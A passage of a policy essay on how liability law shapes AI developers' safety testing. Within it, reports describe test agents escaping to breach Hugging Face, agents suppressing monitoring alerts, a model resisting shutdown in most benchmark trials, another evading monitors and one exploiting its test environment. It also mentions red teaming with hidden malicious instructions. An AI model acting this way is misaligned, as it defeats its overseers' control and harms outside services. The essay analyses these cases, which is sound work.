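Ford's crash tests also became evidence against it. In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind in California, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The tests had shown that the fuel system could fail at fairly low speeds, but Ford had sold the car without changes that would have cost about $15 per car. A jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that figure in 1981.

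*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites this case to explain why companies avoid writing down dangers. It also quotes advice from the legal website FindLaw warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company.

Ford could have escaped most of this trouble by fixing the car. AI developers often can't fix a weakness completely, which makes knowing about it riskier for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of harm and that victims would have a 30 per cent chance of winning in court. The developer's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $3 million. A test then reveals the weakness, and the developer halves the risk. If the record of what it knew doubles the victims' chance of winning, its expected liability is still $3 million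 (0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million). If punitive damages also double the payment, its expected liability rises to $6 million, twice what it was before the test, even though the model is now half as likely to do the harm.

American courts generally don't let claimants use repairs that a company made after an injury to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. No general rule gives the same protection to tests the company ran before the injury. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating an AI system's safety design as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. If courts adopted that approach, technical records could become even more important.

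### Why ignorance may not help

Skipping the test may not protect a developer from liability. American product-liability law generally treats a manufacturer as knowing about the dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers in a case brought by an insulation worker, Clarence Borel, holding that manufacturers had to keep up with scientific knowledge and test their products. Even if courts decide an AI model isn't a product, they could reach a similar result in an ordinary negligence case by finding that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

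Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied when the law gives people the right incentive to learn about risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the finding that strict liability does, while negligence may or may not, depending on the details of the rule. One such detail is whether a court considers only the care someone took or also whether they should have learned more.

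In another invented example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and a flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The average harm is $20 million. A fix costs $50 million, which is too much to spend on a flaw that probably isn't there. A $3 million test would show whether the flaw exists. A developer that runs the test and fixes any flaw it finds pays $3 million every time and another $50 million one time in ten, for an average of $8 million.

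| Legal rule | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million | $8 million |
| Negligence, if the court asks what the developer knew | Nothing | $8 million |
| Negligence, if the court asks what it should have known | $20 million | $8 million |

If the court considers only what the developer knew, a developer unaware of the flaw behaved reasonably and owes nothing, while one that found it would have to fix it. If the court considers what the developer should have known, it will see that a $3 million test was well worth running and make the developer pay for skipping it.

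A real developer can't be sure which question a court will ask. In this example, it will run the test if it thinks a court is more than 40 per cent likely to fault it for not doing so, because 40 per cent of $20 million is $8 million. A court is much more likely to fault it for skipping a test that all its competitors run than for skipping a new test of a new danger.

A developer has more reason to avoid testing when it can't pay for all the harm its model might cause. Suppose a flawed model instead has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The average harm is the same, but a developer that can pay only $50 billion would expect to lose at most $10 million by not testing. It would run the test only if it thought a court was more than 80 per cent likely to fault it. If the harm were $5 trillion, but rare enough that the average stayed the same, the developer would expect to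 lose at most $200,000 by not testing and would never run the test.

Fear of punitive damages does little to discourage tests for disasters that would ruin the developer anyway. It probably does most to discourage tests for harms that a developer could survive but not fully prevent.

Negligence law can also make people too eager to learn about their risks. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Kaplow and Shavell argued that people who meet the legal standard of care avoid all liability, so learning how to meet it may be worth more to them than to society.

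Insurance can discourage a company from learning how dangerous its product is. A company that doesn't know can buy cover at a price based on the average risk, but one that finds out first may have to pay much more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company can value avoiding that risk more than the information, under strict liability as well as negligence. They assume that the company dislikes risk, which fits a small firm better than a giant one, and that it could pay for any accident in full, which excludes catastrophes.

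### What lawyers did in cybersecurity

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers often run the response. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

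Companies put lawyers in charge of testing partly to gain attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications confidential when a client seeks legal advice. The privilege can extend to a technical expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A related rule protects documents that a company produces because it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

Courts are less willing to protect a report from disclosure if it looks like ordinary business advice, so lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They also restricted who could read the findings, insisted on investigators who didn't know the client's systems well, and routinely refused to share written findings with insurers, regulators and the police.

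Lawyers became more secretive after a federal court in 2020 ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a breach of the bank's systems. The bank had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical employees, which suggested to the court that the report served a business purpose. The Stack reports that none of the 21 lawyers in one study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and that about half routinely told them not to.

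Security tests done before an attack have less protection from disclosure. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross was breached in 2015, it tried to withhold audits from the previous two years. The court did not allow this because the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers had supervised them. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which quotes the same study, reports that some lawyers responded to the general risk of disclosure by trying to prevent risk assessments that marked glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels or "high-risk" warnings.

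The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, but they don't measure how many later attacks the missing reports would have prevented. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that the secrecy helps lawyers stay in charge.

Schwarcz and Wolff extended the comparison to AI in 2025, warning about relying on liability and insurance to make AI safer. The comparison seems closest for investigations after an AI system has done harm. It is weaker for tests before launch, because developers also use good results to reassure customers and governments.

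### Privilege for AI red teaming

A company seeking privilege for red teaming has its outside lawyers hire the testers, set the legal questions, receive the results and then advise it. Eichen and colleagues advise keeping legal and technical testing separate, which is consistent with the cybersecurity cases. In one, the court protected a consultant's work for the restaurant chain Arby's because the lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether Arby's complied with payment card rules.

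A test of whether a chatbot breaks consumer protection law is much like the work for Arby's. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is more like Premera's audits, because the developer needs the result to decide whether to release the model. A developer that worries its records could be used against it can therefore test for deceptive claims more safely than for dangerous capabilities. Privilege gives developers another reason to focus on harms the law already recognizes.

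Even where privilege applies, it covers communications, not the underlying facts. Claimants couldn't read the lawyers' report, but they could still question an engineer under oath about what the model did.

When a company's lawyers keep test findings confidential, its engineers may receive a list of changes without the examples that explain them. Other developers can't check their own models for the same weakness, and outside researchers can't repeat the test. If the company shows the report to an insurer or a regulator, it may lose legal privilege over it. This secrecy matters much more when the finding is a way of getting a model to help with a cyberattack, which might also work on competitors' models, than when it is a defamatory answer about one person.

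### Compulsory records

Casper and colleagues would take away the developer's choice about what to record. They propose 15 policies, most of which would require developers to document things such as their risk assessments, security measures or how they would shut a model down. Governments would see the full records and the public would see edited versions. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.

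At present a developer may look better in court with no record than with a bad one. Under these rules a missing record would break the law, and a thin one would look careless beside a competitor's. The best defence would be to test thoroughly and act on the results. Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had adopted the policy on comparing records in court. Their claim that companies suppress records rests mainly on the Pinto case and the FindLaw advice, but the cybersecurity interviews also support it.

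*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) finds that firms investigate more when they can keep bad results to themselves, because a firm that must disclose whatever it learns may prefer not to learn it. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society, both when firms face no liability and when they are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well, because firms don't mind revealing what they know.

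This is a strong argument against a law that requires disclosure but not testing. Casper and colleagues want to require the risk assessments too, so that a developer couldn't refuse to look. But legislators can require only the tests they can describe. A developer could run weak versions of those, and needn't look for a danger that nobody had listed. Comparing developers' records wouldn't help if they had all skipped the same test.

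### Protection for developers that test

Governments could instead stop claimants from using a developer's tests against it. Most American states protect hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors in this way, and some protect companies' audits of their own pollution.

In the earlier example of the partly fixed model, this protection would keep the victims' chance of winning at three in ten. The developer's exposure would fall from $3 million to $1.5 million, so it would gain from the test. But the victims would lose some of their best evidence, even if the developer had ignored the result. With the same protection, Ford might have kept its crash tests from the jury.

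A safe harbour reduces the penalties for a company that meets certain conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reduces its fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. An AI version could rule out punitive damages for a developer that ran a recognised test, reported the result to a regulator and fixed what it could. Victims could still claim compensation. This seems better than a blanket privilege for test results, because a developer that tested and then ignored the result would get no protection.

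Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping investigators' work on cyberattacks confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could discuss a failure frankly, and the developer would still have to report what the model had done. But none of these protections gives a developer a reason to test for a harm it would never have to pay for.

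### When the test itself does harm

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's experimental models could hack. According to the state's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

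California now says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also uses the company's own research against it. According to Boone, it points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports came out after the attack, so they can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but they may help the state argue that the danger continues.

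Disclosing too little may also have added to OpenAI's legal exposure. California accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The state also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for every misled customer, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

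Such suits give developers a good reason to contain their tests better. OpenAI says it is adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. But developers could also run fewer or weaker dangerous-capability tests. In the three-hazard example, the catastrophe test cost $10 million and was worth $12.5 million to the developer. A 1 per cent chance that the test itself would lead to a $250 million payment would cancel that $2.5 million gain, although society would still gain almost $2.5 billion from the test.

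California's suit is too recent to show which response will be more common. The state objects to inadequate safeguards and misleading statements, not to testing as such, and a court order about containment could reflect that. A penalty for every escape, however careful the developer had been, would fall most heavily on the companies that test the most, because a developer that never ran such tests would have no escapes to report.

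## What AI developers test in practice

A developer that ranked its tests by legal exposure would test heavily for harms that people already sue over, such as dangerous medical advice and discrimination. It would do little testing for pandemic risks or for losses too scattered to produce claims, and it would add tests soon after each new kind of lawsuit. Developers publish enough about their testing for outsiders to check these predictions, at least roughly.

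The published record is biased, however. A company that wants legal privilege for a test has to keep the results confidential, so the tests that would best support the theory are the least likely to be published.

### Counting benchmark questions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous to society as a whole. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in well-known public benchmarks test for each one. They chose five benchmarks that large developers often report and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Experts classified 597 of the questions by hand, and an AI model that had largely agreed with them then classified all 194,955. A question could count towards more than one category.

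| What the questions test for | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

At first sight, this strongly supports the theory. False statements and discrimination lead to lawsuits, while the categories with few or no questions include the most likely sources of a disaster that no company could pay for.

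But most of the questions in these totals come from two benchmarks. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 59 per cent, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, supplies another 30 per cent. University researchers wrote both before ChatGPT came out. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the hallucination figure because Prandi and colleagues counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Developers run MMLU to show how much a model knows, not to prepare for a defamation suit. BBQ fits the theory better, but only two of the five developers whose documents Prandi's team reviewed, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported using it.

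The study also leaves out developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities and the work of outside specialists such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues defend this choice by saying that such tests are often confidential and aren't part of any standard public record. That is reasonable if the question is what a regulator can rely on. But the study can't show that developers neglect catastrophic risks, because it omits the tests they would use to look for them. Counting questions is also a poor measure of effort, because putting 10,000 multiple-choice questions to a model takes far less work than running one trial of whether it helps people plan a biological attack.

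Newer benchmarks have begun to fill the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test how safely AI agents behave. Only two date from 2023, and the six that deal mainly with autonomy and human control all appeared in 2025 or 2026. One of those six, RepliBench, uses 86 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Another tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials to see whether they would resist being shut down, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97 per cent of its trials. Nine more benchmarks cover groups of agents, including agents that collude.

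These numbers make the field look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' safety rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Almost all the benchmarks use artificial environments, and none tests how one agent's mistake spreads through many other agents in real use. Such a failure could leave thousands of people with small losses and nobody to sue.

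### Bias, energy use and other social costs

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at harms closer to the diffuse kind. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

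Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies already covered it, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped.

Changes in developers' own reports are more informative. The table compares the third quarter of each year for four of the seven topics.

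| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Data workers' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Reuel and colleagues describe a decline in reporting on both bias and the environment. The decline is clear for the environment but less clear for bias, because bias scores recovered in the last quarter they studied and some quarters include only a handful of models. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the conditions of data workers, the people who label training data and moderate content.

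The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. An interviewee from one company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company was playing down bias because of the political climate. Another said companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most attention. Interviewees said this was because companies feared for their reputations and because such content was relatively easy to measure.

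Legal exposure explains only part of this pattern. It is consistent with developers' silence about emissions, because nobody has a realistic claim against a developer for the tiny share of carbon dioxide that comes from a training run. But it doesn't explain why reporting on bias fell between 2022 and 2024, since discrimination is illegal. The interviews suggest that sales, politics and public image matter at least as much as lawsuits, although ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is.

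The scores also measure what developers publish rather than what they test. A developer knows its electricity bill even if it doesn't publish it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which cover subjects such as biological weapons. So neither of the two big surveys of developers' testing covers tests for catastrophes in detail.

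### Catastrophes in the system cards

Those tests appear mainly in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, on 1 September. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. It had rated an earlier family of models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July. Google DeepMind publishes its tests for severe risks separately, as in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

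| Harm | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, July and September 2026 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | About 16 pages | GPT-5.6 rated High | Covered |
| Hacking | About 14 pages | GPT-6 Astra rated Critical | Covered |
| Speeding up AI research | About 9 pages | GPT-5.6 rated below High | Covered |
| Models acting against people's intentions | About 49 pages | New set of tests | Exploratory tests |
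| Suicide and self-harm | About 3 pages | Covered, with extra tests for under-18s | Outside the report's scope |
| Emotional reliance on the model | No section of its own | Tests for under-18s | Outside the report's scope |

Anthropic's card has nearly 90 pages on the first four rows and about 13 on child safety, mental health, bias and election integrity combined. Page counts are a crude measure, and the longest section also covers everyday faults such as making up facts. Still, a developer that cared only about probable lawsuits probably wouldn't divide its attention this way.

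The card also has no section on copyright, defamation or privacy, although a copyright case had just cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. This omission is limited evidence of Anthropic's testing priorities, because no test of the finished model would have prevented that case, which concerned pirated books Anthropic had collected, and Anthropic may test for legal problems in private.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It added that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". A claimant could use any of these statements to help prove that the company had foreseen a disaster. California is already using OpenAI's research this way.

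Outsiders do some of the testing too. According to Anthropic, METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model poses a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but published it. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, to test whether malicious instructions hidden in outside material could hijack GPT-6 Astra.

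Other developers do less, or used to. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies and found more than ten biological and chemical tests at Anthropic and none at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same year, Fortune reported that Google and Meta had been criticized for thin reports on new models, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) now covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, much as the larger developers' reports do.

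Anthropic did very well in the Future of Life Institute's comparison but rather badly in Reuel and colleagues'. Its reports averaged 0.51 out of 3 across the seven social topics, with zero for both environmental impact and data workers' conditions. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18 and OpenAI 0.74. Judging by the public record, a developer can take catastrophes seriously and still report very little about diffuse harm.

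### Did the suicide lawsuits lead to new tests?

Mental health should provide the best evidence for the theory, because a new kind of lawsuit appeared there suddenly. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November.

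OpenAI published new mental-health results on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued the company. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut poor responses by 65 to 80 per cent. In a blog post the same day, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

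This work began before the lawsuit, though it looks like a reaction to it. OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch on 7 August, 19 days before the Raines sued, that it was developing better benchmarks for emotional distress. It had also discussed emotional reliance as a risk in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, without publishing scores for it, and it already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

The Raines' suit can't have started this work, though it may have sped it up. The case against Character.AI could have had an earlier effect, since any company with a popular chatbot could see that it might be sued next. The effect of a lawsuit is also hard to separate from the effect of the death behind it, because the same death can lead a family to sue, journalists to investigate and a company's own staff to demand better tests.

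Later additions fit the theory about equally well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included tests for users under 18 "for the first time". The under-18 tests appeared a year after the Raines sued and two months after Florida did, but before the eight states filed suits that concentrate on children. By September, OpenAI was reporting six tests for under-18s, covering self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

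Lawsuits probably affected which of these tests OpenAI published and how quickly. But the large developers had adopted policies on testing for catastrophic risks by 2024, even though nobody had sued over an AI-assisted pandemic or a model that escaped human control.

### Why test for a disaster nobody could pay for?

The immediate reason a company runs a particular test is usually its own policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines levels of dangerous capability for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, and sets out matching safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted similar policies in 2023. Such a policy explains why the company runs the test but not why it wrote the policy, which it can always rewrite.

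Regulation now gives these tests some legal backing. Anthropic says its card is partly meant to meet a California law and the European code of practice. But neither applied when the companies first adopted their policies, so the testing began for other reasons. Regulation may be why it continues, and why companies that had lagged behind now report on the same subjects.

Commercial motives may also explain some of this testing. Anthropic sells a product, powered by Mythos 5.1, that searches customers' code for security flaws. A test showing that the model is very good at finding such flaws is both a warning and an advertisement. The same is partly true of biology tests, because drug companies want a capable model. Commercial motives can't explain tests of whether a model deceives its supervisors, which are a large part of both recent cards and make poor advertising.

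Many people at these companies also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. This belief is hard to distinguish from public relations unless a company gives something up to act on it, as some have done while competing for market share. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not yet meet its new safeguards. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests while it works to improve the filters.

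These measures are only modest evidence of belief. They are safeguards rather than tests. OpenAI also tightened its internal controls after the attack on Hugging Face, so it may also have wanted to avoid another scandal or a lawsuit.

Belief and company policy seem the most likely reasons the leading developers began testing for catastrophic risks, because the laws came later and sales explain only some of the tests. Regulation and sales now help sustain the testing, but a new chief executive with different beliefs could still cut it back, and liability alone would give the company little reason to restore it.

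The developers may still test too little. In the three-hazard example, the catastrophe test was worth $2.5 billion to society, which would justify far more work than any system card describes. Some of the existing tests are also weak. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, could run an online influence campaign. The score was high enough to suggest dangerous skill, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for its models and used simulated people as the targets.

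### Slow harms get the least attention

The evidence of neglect is stronger for diffuse harm than for the other two suspected blind spots. The leading developers give a great deal of attention to catastrophes and to some harms that money can't repair, such as suicide. But developers publish little about environmental harm and less about data workers, and Anthropic's long card has no section on whether people lose skills or judgement by relying on a model.

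Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers put off testing for slow harms because these take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to a cause. Internal testers, who are mostly technically skilled adults, may also miss what would confuse a child or an older person. Williams and Scurrell say that later adulthood combines more kinds of vulnerability than any other stage of life, yet nobody has built a set of tests for it. They are arguing for outside evaluation, and they infer developers' motives from incentives rather than from evidence inside the companies. Their inference gets some support from the contrast with teenagers, who now have their own tests after several prominent lawsuits.

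Fear of lawsuits may even lead developers to test for some diffuse harms. Most people who depend too much on a chatbot will never sue, but a few cases end in death, and families do sue over those. A developer that tests for emotional reliance because of these cases may also help the many people with milder problems. Lost skill doesn't prompt similar lawsuits, because its worst results, such as a missed cancer, are so hard to trace to the AI.

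The main rival explanation is that these harms are hard to measure. A tester can check in seconds whether a model has given instructions for making a bomb, whereas dependence and lost skill build up over months. Even OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance grade the model's replies in difficult conversations, not what happens to users afterwards. Williams and Scurrell cite a rise in reported AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but such counts don't help much here because a gradual loss of skill isn't an incident.

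To find out whether a year with its model leaves young programmers less able to work alone, a developer would have to follow them for a year, and by then it would have replaced the model several times. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation for the neglect of diffuse harms. Energy use is fairly easy to measure, and developers reported it in some detail in 2022 before mostly stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI work on measuring whether a model might secretly resist human control, even though that is extremely hard. Developers work on hard problems when they have fears of their own or face pressure from a regulator, a customer or a grieving family, and most diffuse harms don't yet prompt either.

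## Strict liability and punitive damages

If liability gives developers too little reason to test for the worst harms, legislators and courts could increase that liability. Strict liability would make developers pay more often, because claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, and punitive damages would increase the amount developers owe when they lose.

### What strict liability would do to the ranking

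In the three-hazard example, suppose strict liability raised q, the chance of payment, from 0.5 to 0.9 for both the litigated injuries and the catastrophe. The catastrophe test, which costs $10 million, would then be worth $22.5 million to the developer instead of $12.5 million. But the injuries test would still rank first, because its value would rise from $125 million to $225 million. The developer would still get less than 1 per cent of what the catastrophe test is worth to society. The value of the diffuse-loss test would hardly rise, because so few of those victims would sue.

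Strict liability would help most with disasters that a developer could pay for. If an accident led to $3.6 billion in damages, raising the victims' chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent would nearly double the developer's expected savings from preventing it.

Strict liability would also give developers a reason to run tests too new for a court to expect under negligence, because they would have to pay for the harm even if they had not been negligent. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) treats this as a major advantage, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

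Weil has also argued that negligence law fails when nobody knows how to prevent a model's misbehaviour, because the developer then hasn't neglected any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

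Developers have instead pointed to their tests. When OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025, it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. That defence would fail under strict liability, and losing it could make developers less careful about harms they can't pay for.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the average cost of the accidents that remain, assuming victims always sue and win.

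| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's average total | Society's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. If a court applying negligence would excuse any developer with the advanced programme, the developer chooses that one, at a total cost of $50 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. But on these numbers the developer would never adopt the comprehensive one, because it can keep the basic programme for an average of $60 million even if it always loses in court. If the court also excused the developer for accidents that the advanced programme would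 not have prevented, keeping the basic programme would cost only $35 million, and the developer would not adopt the advanced one either.

### Is training a frontier model abnormally dangerous?

American courts could apply strict liability without a new law if they decided that training or releasing a frontier model was abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. They would consider how great the risk is, how far reasonable care could reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society.

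In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that frontier models now fit this description. OpenAI's escaped agents had breached at least four outside services by late July, and developers themselves say safeguards for such models will always be imperfect. If care cannot remove all the risk, a jury shouldn't have to decide how careful the developer was. Porcaro admits the case is not certain to succeed, because courts have mostly used the doctrine for physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data.

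RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) is a guide to existing law for developers and policymakers. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote it, sees further obstacles to strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in his 2026 article. Courts usually apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common use. That exclusion may come to cover building models with dangerous abilities, which more companies will soon be able to do. It is also unclear which abilities should count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in simple code probably does not, and many models fall in between.

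Product liability is the other existing route. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, which allowed design-defect claims to proceed. But product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply if a thief stole a model, or if a model escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

Strict liability could also penalise safety measures. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) points out that because a filter's purpose is to stop harmful content, any harmful answer that gets through could count as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax". To avoid it, a developer might leave the filter out.

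A legislature could avoid these doctrinal problems by writing a new rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for the next five years.

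The bill would count harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event. Chatbot advice that seriously injured 500 people one at a time could therefore qualify. Victims could bring class actions, developers could not force them into arbitration, and the six-year limit for suing would start only when they discovered the injury. These provisions would make compensation more likely for some harms that spread slowly.

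Strict liability and punitive damages would do less for the largest harms. The Future of Life Institute argues for its bill on the grounds that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, business user or insurer could absorb. The developer might not be able to absorb it either. The bill would help somewhat by letting victims claim the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model, which could bring in a second company's assets. But two companies with $200 billion each would cover only 8 per cent of a $5 trillion loss.

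### Weil's formula for punitive damages

Weil's proposal is to collect money for a catastrophe before it happens. When a developer's model does some smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done something much worse, the court would make the developer pay for that larger risk too. Weil gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one claimant are

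S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm that victims could never collect for, because it would bankrupt the developer, exceed its insurance, stop the courts from working or leave nobody alive.
- C_P is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
- C_T is the total compensation that the developer could expect to owe for harms it can pay for.
- E_P is an elasticity. It measures how much the uncollectable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this claimant's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the larger risk, E_P is 1. If they cut the larger risk by only 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2.
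- E_A is the average elasticity across all the harms the developer can pay for.

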